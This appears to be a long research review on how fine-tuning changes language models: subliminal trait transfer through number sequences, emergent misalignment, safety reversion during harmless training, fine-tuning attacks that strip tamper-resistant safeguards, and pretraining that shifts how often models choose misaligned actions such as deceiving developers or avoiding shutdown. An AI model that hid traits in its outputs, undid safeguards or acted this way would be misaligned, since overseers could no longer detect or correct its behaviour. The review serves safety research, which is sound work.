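In the main experiment of "Subliminal Learning", researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had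 no comparable effect.

Teacher models also passed on misalignment in this way. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct ones that showed no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

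Traits generally passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same weights. They didn't pass reliably between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. Showing the student the numbers in a prompt, without training on them, had no effect. These results suggest that the numbers contained no readable reference to owls, because other models should have been able to pick one up.

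A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change, Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about *g*·Δ, where *g* lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. With a squared-error loss, a training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights in proportion to (*g*·Δ)*g*. The component of this movement along Δ is proportional to (*g*·Δ)², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to Δ, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single small step from identical weights. Their experiments used many steps on filtered text, so the theorem makes the result plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

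### Does it depend on LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the animal experiments on open-weight models and found that the effect depends heavily on the adapter's rank. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5 7B student named the wolf as its favourite animal after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time. All the training examples began with Qwen's usual system prompt.

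| Adapter rank | Tested with the same system prompt | Tested with no system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The best rank varied by animal, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. This is strong evidence that shared context matters, at least for animal preferences.

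The dispute is partly about what counts as subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues proved that training pulls the student towards the teacher, including in full fine-tuning, but not that the pull is strong enough to change the student's favourite animal. With full fine-tuning, the student might fit the numbers in some other way, with a pull too weak to notice, so both results can be correct.

OpenAI also doesn't disclose whether its fine-tuning service uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects through this service. Those results are compatible with Nief and colleagues' explanation if the service uses LoRA, but count against it if the service uses full fine-tuning. Until someone runs both methods on the same OpenAI model, the broad claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper isn't fully supported. Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect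 in a small image classifier with no adapter, which suggests that LoRA isn't necessary in every network.

Even if the effect depends on LoRA, it would still matter to most downstream users, since they are likely to be using LoRA. They can adjust the rank and the system prompt, both of which can affect which unintended traits appear. Nief and colleagues tried higher ranks than Cloud and colleagues had, and so found the effect for more animals in Qwen.

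### Reducing side effects

Checking the training data is the obvious first step, and the check doesn't have to catch every error. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset size at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. A few mistakes in the archive's old replies are unlikely to cause this problem. The researchers warn that these shares aren't safe limits, since deliberate attacks on training data have worked with much smaller amounts of bad data.

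If a user needs to train on unusual examples, adding an honest explanation to the prompts may help. In the experiment with openly requested insecure code, this prevented broad misalignment with the same training answers. The user has to rewrite the prompts, and the trained behaviour may then depend on the explanation being present. That would suit an archive that wants old spellings only when quoting old newspapers.

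Less evidence supports regularisation, which penalises large changes during training. With LoRA, such a penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced learning somewhat, and its effect on misalignment may be different. In Awasthi and colleagues' simple models, spillover still varied with the overlap when they penalised changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning-rate schedules and found no large gain in harmlessness at a similar training loss.

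Stopping training early to avoid misalignment can mean giving up some of the improvement the user wants. Betley and colleagues checked a Qwen model every 10 training steps and found that signs of misalignment became distinguishable after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task kept improving.

Repairing a model afterwards can take little data. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had mainly suppressed the side effects rather than the insecure coding itself.

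Steering the activations while the model runs is a weaker remedy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two ways of steering it towards honesty reduced this rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. Both also made it score higher on an honesty test than the original model, so a model can do well on one test while still giving misaligned answers on another. The user also has to keep applying the steering, which requires access to the activations.

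Even with these measures, the archive still needs to compare the model before and after training. It should keep a fixed set of prompts on unrelated subjects and run them on both versions, with and without the usual system prompt. Some of the prompts should use the format of the training examples, because side effects are often strongest there. Finding rare problems requires many answers. If one answer in 100 is bad, a test with 100 answers has a 63% chance of showing at least one bad answer, and a test with 300 has a 95% chance.

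Internal features can give an earlier warning than misalignment scores. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Measuring this feature requires access to the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder for the model. A customer of a hosted service normally has neither, and a small archive probably couldn't build the autoencoder.

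Users who train on machine-written examples should also find out which model wrote them. Suppose a partner library fine-tunes the same base model the archive uses, then offers the archive 10,000 replies written by the fine-tuned model. Training on those replies could pass on a trait that a reader might not notice in them. Replies from a model with a different base would carry less risk of subliminal learning, though they could still contain errors or a visible slant.

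Side effects are further evidence that a small adapter can change more than a model's surface. Emergent misalignment can occur even with a single rank-1 adapter, according to research that Betley and colleagues cite. Side effects are also evidence that a user can change a model this much without being in control of it. A user who trains a model on flawed code chooses what code it will write, but not the opinions about enslaving humanity that come with it. Those opinions depend on associations the model formed in pretraining, and the upstream developer probably didn't choose them either.

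## Whether old behaviour is removed or only covered over

Suppose the archive's corrections work, and its model describes the border war fairly in every test. The developer's account could be gone from the weights, or it could still be there but not appear in the answers. The model would pass the same tests either way, but if the old account is still there, next year's training on newspapers might bring it back.

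### A test for erasure

A researcher can test whether fine-tuning removed a behaviour or only covered it over by measuring how easily the behaviour comes back. The researcher trains the fine-tuned model to show the behaviour again and counts the examples this takes, then does the same with a similar model that never had the behaviour. If the two models need about the same number of examples, fine-tuning removed the behaviour. If the fine-tuned model needs far fewer, fine-tuning only covered it over.

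If 50 examples bring back the developer's account of the war, and a model that has never read about the war needs 2,000 to learn it, then relearning takes 2.5% as many examples as learning. The archive's training would then have removed very little of that account.

The comparison is necessary because fast relearning has another possible explanation. A model that writes well about wars in general might learn any account of a war from 50 examples, even an account it had never seen.

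A proper comparison model is hard to get because someone would have to repeat the pretraining without any text about the war. The archive could approximate the comparison by inventing a war, writing an equally slanted account of it, and counting how many examples its model needs to learn that account. The reversion experiments described below lack a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, so they can show that a behaviour returns easily but not how much of it the model had kept.

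### Evidence from inside networks

Researchers have also looked for traces of old behaviour in models' activations. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning mainly adjusts abilities a model already has. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that DPO training against toxic language left the toxic features in place and taught the model to bypass them. If so, later training could bring the toxic language back just by disrupting the bypass.

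Many later studies use sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both about equally well, which suggests that the chat models still used mostly the same features. The main change was in when those features became active. Some base-model features had started to respond to harmful instructions, and altering them confirmed that they helped produce refusals. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones.

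The method is biased towards that conclusion, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can represent the chat model only in terms of the base model's features. Anything new would end up in the reconstruction error, where the few features known to exist only after post-training would be easy to miss.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths mainly shifted a small subset of features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a larger change in Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. After the model was trained on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity between the features was only 0.557.

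These two figures can be reconciled. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A feature becomes active only above a threshold, so a shift of that size can switch many features on or off. The autoencoder may also describe the changed model less accurately, which would lower the second figure further. Chopra also found that training repeatedly disrupted features unrelated to the task.

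Fine-tuning may not always preserve the original features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Standard fine-tuning changed both the directions in which the model represented images and how active each feature was. Averaging the old and new weights partly reversed these changes. Language models may behave differently.

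Narrow fine-tuning can also add traces of the training data to a model's activations, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference, the fine-tuned model wrote text that resembled its training data. For example, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences wrote about "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

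An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Anyone with both sets of weights could therefore learn a lot about a user's private training data. The archive should consider this before publishing a model trained on confidential enquiries.

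Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along that direction with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, but in two of the three models tested, predictions of ordinary text improved, so the narrow training had been partly covering up something the model could still do.

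Adding one ordinary document to the training data for every ten about the false fact greatly reduced the traces. In one small Llama model, this also made the false fact harder to implant. Broad conversational training left few or no traces, so experiments on narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to the effects of a developer's own post-training.

Evidence from inside networks shows that fine-tuning often leaves old features in place, but this doesn't settle whether it masks or erases a behaviour, because the model may need the same features for other tasks. Even if the archive's model never described the war from the foreign government's side, it would still need that government's vocabulary to translate its speeches.

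### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend disproportionately on the first few tokens of an answer (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2025). Poppi and Lukas cite this as one reason safety training is fragile (*A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

Suppose safety training raises the chance that an answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal from 10% to 99%, but barely changes how the model continues after "Sure, here is". The other 1% of answers would be about as harmful as before, and later training would only have to change the opening words to bring back most of the harmful answers.

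The finding shows where in an answer the change occurs, but it can't show whether the change will last. A change could be easy or hard to reverse whether it affects a few tokens or every sentence.

### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect masking. It argues that models are "elastic" in two ways. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep the output distribution it learned in pretraining. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction, and it tends to return faster the more fine-tuning it has had.

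The argument rests on treating a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, software can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model with a lower loss produces smaller files. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. If it compresses several datasets together, it reduces the total size most by favouring the largest one.

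The theorem involves three datasets. *D*₁ is large, like the pretraining text, *D*₂ is much smaller, like the fine-tuning data, and *D*₃ is a new dataset much smaller than *D*₂. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, and let *l* be the size of *D*₃ divided by the size of *D*₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses *D*₁ and *D*₂, on a scale that makes them comparable, then

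dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*)

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As the new dataset grows, the model's fit to the small dataset therefore changes about *k* times as fast as its fit to the large one.

Ji and colleagues compare a model trained on two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, so the looser one stretches further. A spring's stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and its stretch corresponds to the change in KL divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset.

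About 1,700 times as many tokens were used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model as were used in its second round of supervised fine-tuning. A pull that stretched the pretraining spring by a millimetre would stretch the fine-tuning spring by 1.7 metres. The archive's 3,000 replies contain about 900,000 tokens. If its model had the same amount of pretraining, the ratio would be about 6.6 million, and the same pull would stretch the archive's spring by 6.6 kilometres.

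### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Across three Llama models and three datasets, training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons.

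The largest gap for Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instructions was 0.167 against 0.235, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 on another dataset. The consistency is impressive, but a lower loss can also mean that the text is easier to predict. If the earlier copies wrote simpler answers, any model would imitate them with a lower loss, whether or not it tended to return to its earlier state.

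In the rebound experiments, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe answers to questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed.

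The models' lower final scores are better evidence for rebound than their faster drop, because a higher starting score could explain only the faster drop. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small open model TinyLlama that had more pretraining. However, the later training always deliberately opposed the first round. The results show that a few hundred examples can undo much of the effect of several thousand, but not that training on an unrelated subject would do the same.

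### Does the theorem describe real training?

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, but real training happens in stages. When the archive trains the model on newspapers, the pretraining text is no longer in the data, so nothing in the loss rewards the model for continuing to predict that text, however much of it there was. Pretraining still affects the result because it set the starting weights.

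The order of training can matter more than the amount of data. Minder and colleagues compared narrowly fine-tuned models with their base models, so the difference included all of the developer's post-training as well as the narrow training. Their agent identified the purpose of the narrow training about as well as when that training was the only difference. The most recent dataset was still easy to detect, although it was much smaller than the earlier ones and should have been the hardest to detect if only size mattered.

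The theorem also assumes that the datasets are separate and independent. In practice they overlap, since web text contains polite answers, refusals and fair accounts of wars. If the pretraining text already supports a behaviour, the size of the pretraining dataset could help preserve that behaviour.

Ji and colleagues also assume that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They call this assumption the main limitation of their theory and say that researchers need to measure the real distribution.

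Finally, the theorem applies only when the new dataset is very small compared with *D*₂. The archive's newspapers might contain a billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as its replies, so the theorem can't be used to predict how training on them would affect the house style. For real training, the elasticity argument is better treated as a hypothesis with some experimental support than as a proven law.

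### Drift during harmless training

Several 2026 studies examined the more common case, in which later training is unrelated to the behaviour that changes. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked which harmless examples do the most damage. They calculated the gradient for each of 15,000 ordinary instructions to measure how large a correction that example would make to the weights, then fine-tuned models on different selections of 3,000.

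Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 2.1% of the harmful requests in a test. The rate rose to 5.8% after fine-tuning on examples with medium gradients, 12.7% with randomly selected examples, and 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients. Fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one.

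This fits the idea of reversion, but many of the large-gradient examples required very short answers from a model that normally writes long ones, so the mismatch in format may have caused part of the damage. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, and found a modest effect in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

Poppi and Lukas measured reversion more directly. To approximate a model that could hold a conversation but had never had safety training, they briefly fine-tuned the base model on ordinary conversations without refusals. They gave this "helpful-only" model and the developer's safety-trained model the same harmful prompts, then subtracted the safety-trained model's average activations from the helpful-only model's. The result is the reversion direction, which points from the safety-trained model to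 the helpful-only one.

They then fine-tuned the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, school maths, or writing structured data. In five runs trained after settling on the test, movement along a reversion direction averaged over several helpful-only models made up 29.5% of the path through the activations. In a simulated comparison with no consistent direction, this share was below 6.8% in 95% of cases. Most of the movement in the real runs was in other directions, so the models weren't simply returning to an earlier state.

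Harmfulness rose as the models moved in this direction, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but there were only 12 measurements, taken at three points in each of four runs. Both quantities tend to rise during training, which would produce a high correlation even if neither affected the other. Harmfulness also didn't rise steadily. In one run, the share of unsafe answers was 0.6% after one training step, 34.6% after 20 and 19.4% after 100.

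### Blocking the reversion direction

To test whether movement along the reversion direction causes the harm, Poppi and Lukas added a term to the training loss that penalised this movement in some runs and rewarded it in others. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after 100 steps of training on harmless instructions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Movement penalised | Movement rewarded |
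| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.4 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 33.8 |

All six models showed the same pattern, and the penalty barely affected how well they learned the new task. This is good evidence that the interventions change safety, but weaker evidence that the reversion direction is special. In separate runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers penalised movement along five random directions instead, and four of the five also made the model safer. On average, the random penalties reduced unsafe answers by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction. The advantage of the reversion direction is that researchers can choose it in advance, whereas they have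 to test random directions to find which ones help.

It's also unclear what the models are reverting to. After 500 steps, the drift in Llama 3.2 3B aligned more closely with the direction towards the helpful-only model, which was never trained to refuse, than with the direction towards the base model (cosine similarities of about 0.77 and 0.56). This differs from the return to the pretraining distribution that Ji and colleagues describe.

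Poppi and Lukas built that assistant themselves, so it was never a stage in the model's real history. It was trained on ordinary instructions, as were the models in some of the later runs, so part of the shared movement could come from learning similar material, as the researchers acknowledge. This objection applies less to the runs on maths and structured data, which moved in the same direction.

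### Rehearsal

A simpler way for users to protect an earlier behaviour is to keep training on examples of it, which is called rehearsal. Poppi and Lukas mixed harmless training data with the safety-trained model's own safe answers to harmful requests. This method did not use the reversion direction, but it still reduced movement along that direction by 30.9% in Llama and 30.3% in Qwen.

On one safety test, rehearsal reduced unsafe answers from 20.7% to 0.4% for Llama and from 18.5% to 1.9% for Qwen. The reduction was proportionally smaller on HarmBench, from 63.0% to 29.0% and from 57.7% to 40.7%, so a user can't judge the protection from a single set of prompts. Although rehearsal removed almost all of the harm on the first test, the models still moved more than two thirds as far along this direction, which makes that distance an unreliable measure of safety.

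### A geometric explanation

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why harmless training might damage safety even if nothing pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. It proposes that a safety behaviour depends on a few directions in the weights along which small changes have large effects. A random update to billions of weights would almost certainly miss these directions. Updates for a real task may also miss them at first, but then curve towards them as training continues.

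If *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, then after training for a short time *t* the weights have changed by approximately

−*tg* + (*t*²/2)*Hg*

Here *H* describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is the initial straight path, and the second is the bend. If the straight path has no component along the sensitive directions but the bend does, movement along them grows with *t*². The damage grows with the square of that movement, or *t*⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply it by 16. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to hold for a while and then collapse.

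The proof applies only to the earliest part of training and assumes that the original model behaves exactly as the safety training intended. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. In their full fine-tuning experiments, a score for how much an update overlaps with those directions mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones. The score didn't clearly predict harm with LoRA, possibly because of intruder dimensions. The team didn't measure the bend because doing so requires too much computation for large models, so the central part of the explanation remains untested.

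The theory also predicts damage rather than reversion. It can explain why a safety-trained model stops refusing, but not why its new answers would resemble an earlier version's. This makes it easier to apply to a downstream user's own changes, because any behaviour that depends on a few sensitive directions would be fragile, regardless of who trained it.

### Whose changes does later training undo?

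Most of this evidence is about the upstream developer's safety training, which downstream users inherit and usually want to keep. A model fine-tuned on school maths may lose some of its refusals without the user noticing, because its maths scores keep improving.

There is much less evidence about whether a user's own changes revert in the same way. In the closest example, Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, then undid the change with a small number of negative ones. A user's later training seldom opposes an earlier round so directly. Poppi and Lukas defined their direction using models that don't refuse, so their results don't predict what happens to a house style.

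The theories give different predictions about how well a downstream user's changes last. If durability depended on the amount of data, these changes would be the most fragile, because users have the least data. But the clear traces left by narrow fine-tuning suggest that the most recent training can have a strong influence even when it is small. A user's change may therefore be secure until the next round of training. After that, like the developer's safety training, it is an earlier and fairly small change that the new data don't reinforce.

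The content of the later data probably matters too. New staff replies would reinforce the archive's house style because they all end with a shelf mark. Newspapers contain no shelf marks, so training on them could weaken that style. Their accounts of the war could also either support or contradict the corrections.

Reversion could help a user who wants to remove something the developer added late in training. Much of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 probably came from post-training, so ordinary fine-tuning might weaken some of its refusals, much as it weakens safety refusals. If a slant comes from the pretraining text, however, reversion would restore the behaviour the user wanted to remove. The archive's problem with the border war may be an example. These are predictions based on safety experiments, not measurements of political slant.

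The archive could test them by adapting the method of Poppi and Lukas. It would keep copies of the model from before and just after the corrections, then train the corrected copy on catalogue descriptions that never mention the war. If its answers about the war moved back towards the original model's, the corrections were reverting. If they got worse in some other way, the new training was damaging the corrections without restoring the old account.

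Rehearsal is a sensible precaution in either case. The archive should keep its examples about the war and mix some of them into every later round of training. A KL penalty with the corrected model as the reference could also help, if the training prompts include questions about the war.

The archive could also start again each year from the developer's original weights and train on all of its material at once, including the newspapers, the replies and the corrections. This takes more computation than training on the new material alone, but every run includes the corrections, and errors from earlier rounds don't build up. It still wouldn't show whether the developer's account was gone. To test that, the archive would have to train a spare copy on a few dozen examples of the old account and compare how quickly the model learns them with how quickly it learns about the invented war.

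## Traits the original developer can make hard to change

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a developer's refusal training, which comes late in training and uses little data. A developer who wants a trait to survive other people's fine-tuning can instead leave material out of pretraining, train the finished model to resist change, or add pretraining material that shapes how the model behaves.

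Most research on these options aims to prevent misuse. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

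### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning about a subject by removing text about it before pretraining. The researchers chose biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They evaluated the models with a public multiple-choice test of related but less dangerous facts.

A language model first drew up a list of technical terms. A program then searched every document for them and flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small classifier also checked the flagged midtraining documents and kept those that looked harmless, so the filter removed only about 5% of all midtraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed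 to train a model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Filtering had little effect on general test scores. The missing knowledge was harder to measure, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test, while guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

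They fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed to see how long the gap would last. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text.

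Unlike most reversion studies, this experiment includes a similar model that never learned the material. Models with safeguards added after pretraining recovered the knowledge far faster than models trained on filtered data learned it, so those safeguards had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

The filtered models' resistance is large only by comparison. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what the models had already trained on, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this isn't much computation, but argue that good data would be harder to get. The public biology test belongs to a set of tests and training texts that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. According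 to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only increase the amount needed.

### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included the summary of a relevant scientific paper with each question. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use such passages. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, but no combination withstood every test.

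Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

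Even for knowledge, data filtering has mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that removing a whole scientific field tends to produce lasting gaps, while removing a niche topic does not. They add that results are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous subject to the midtraining data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The false texts may have made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which can help with multiple-choice questions. The researchers also suspect that the false facts weren't consistent across the texts, as they are in successful synthetic document training.

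### Training a finished model to resist change

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model already has the dangerous knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called TAR for such models. It first applies an ordinary safeguard that suppresses the knowledge, then trains the model against simulated attackers.

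This training has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge. At the outer level, the developer changes the original weights so that the attacker's fine-tuning achieves less. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average of *R*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *K*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after the attacker's fine-tuning, and the average covers several kinds of attacker. *R* is low when the attacked model still does badly on the restricted subject. For dangerous knowledge, this means the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens instead of favouring the right one. *K* is low when the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and represents it internally much as it did originally. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

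The *K* term is needed because a developer could make a model perfectly resistant by filling it with random numbers. *R* measures the model after fine-tuning, whereas ordinary safety training measures only the released model.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR reduced Llama 3 8B's score on the biology test from 70.5% to 28.1%, close to guessing. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged only 35.2%. With four other safeguards, the average rose back to 61–66%. TAR was much less effective for refusals, and it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three restricted subjects.

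An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps, while a later one claims only hundreds. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released models and found that fine-tuning could bring the biology score back above 60%, near that of the unprotected model. They also reproduced the original figures, but those figures didn't show the worst case, which a safeguard against determined attackers has to withstand.

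Qi and colleagues also found more damage to ordinary use than the first tests had shown. The newer TAR model often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, perhaps because the new training had disrupted Meta's refusal training.

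Later safeguards haven't done much better in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, one of which was TAR. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). Every model could score above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its general ability. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of training steps, while in outside tests the best resisted several hundred.

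The 10,000 steps that filtered models withstood are therefore the best result among these studies, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. *TamperBench* focused on refusals and didn't test filtering. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on their own filtered models, and the history of TAR is a reason to wait for outsiders to attack them too.

### Shaping behaviour during pretraining

Developers can also influence a model's tendencies by adding text to pretraining. Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from films about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained on such text behaves as the text describes when it acts as an AI assistant.

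They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text with about 1% machine-written documents added, such as news reports and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

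The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two actions to choose from, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

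| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | New scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits the finding that filtering is a weak way to control tendencies.

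All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, based on Olmo 3's, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A gap this large after so much post-training is good evidence that the original developer's choices can last. Some judgement biases also seem to last.

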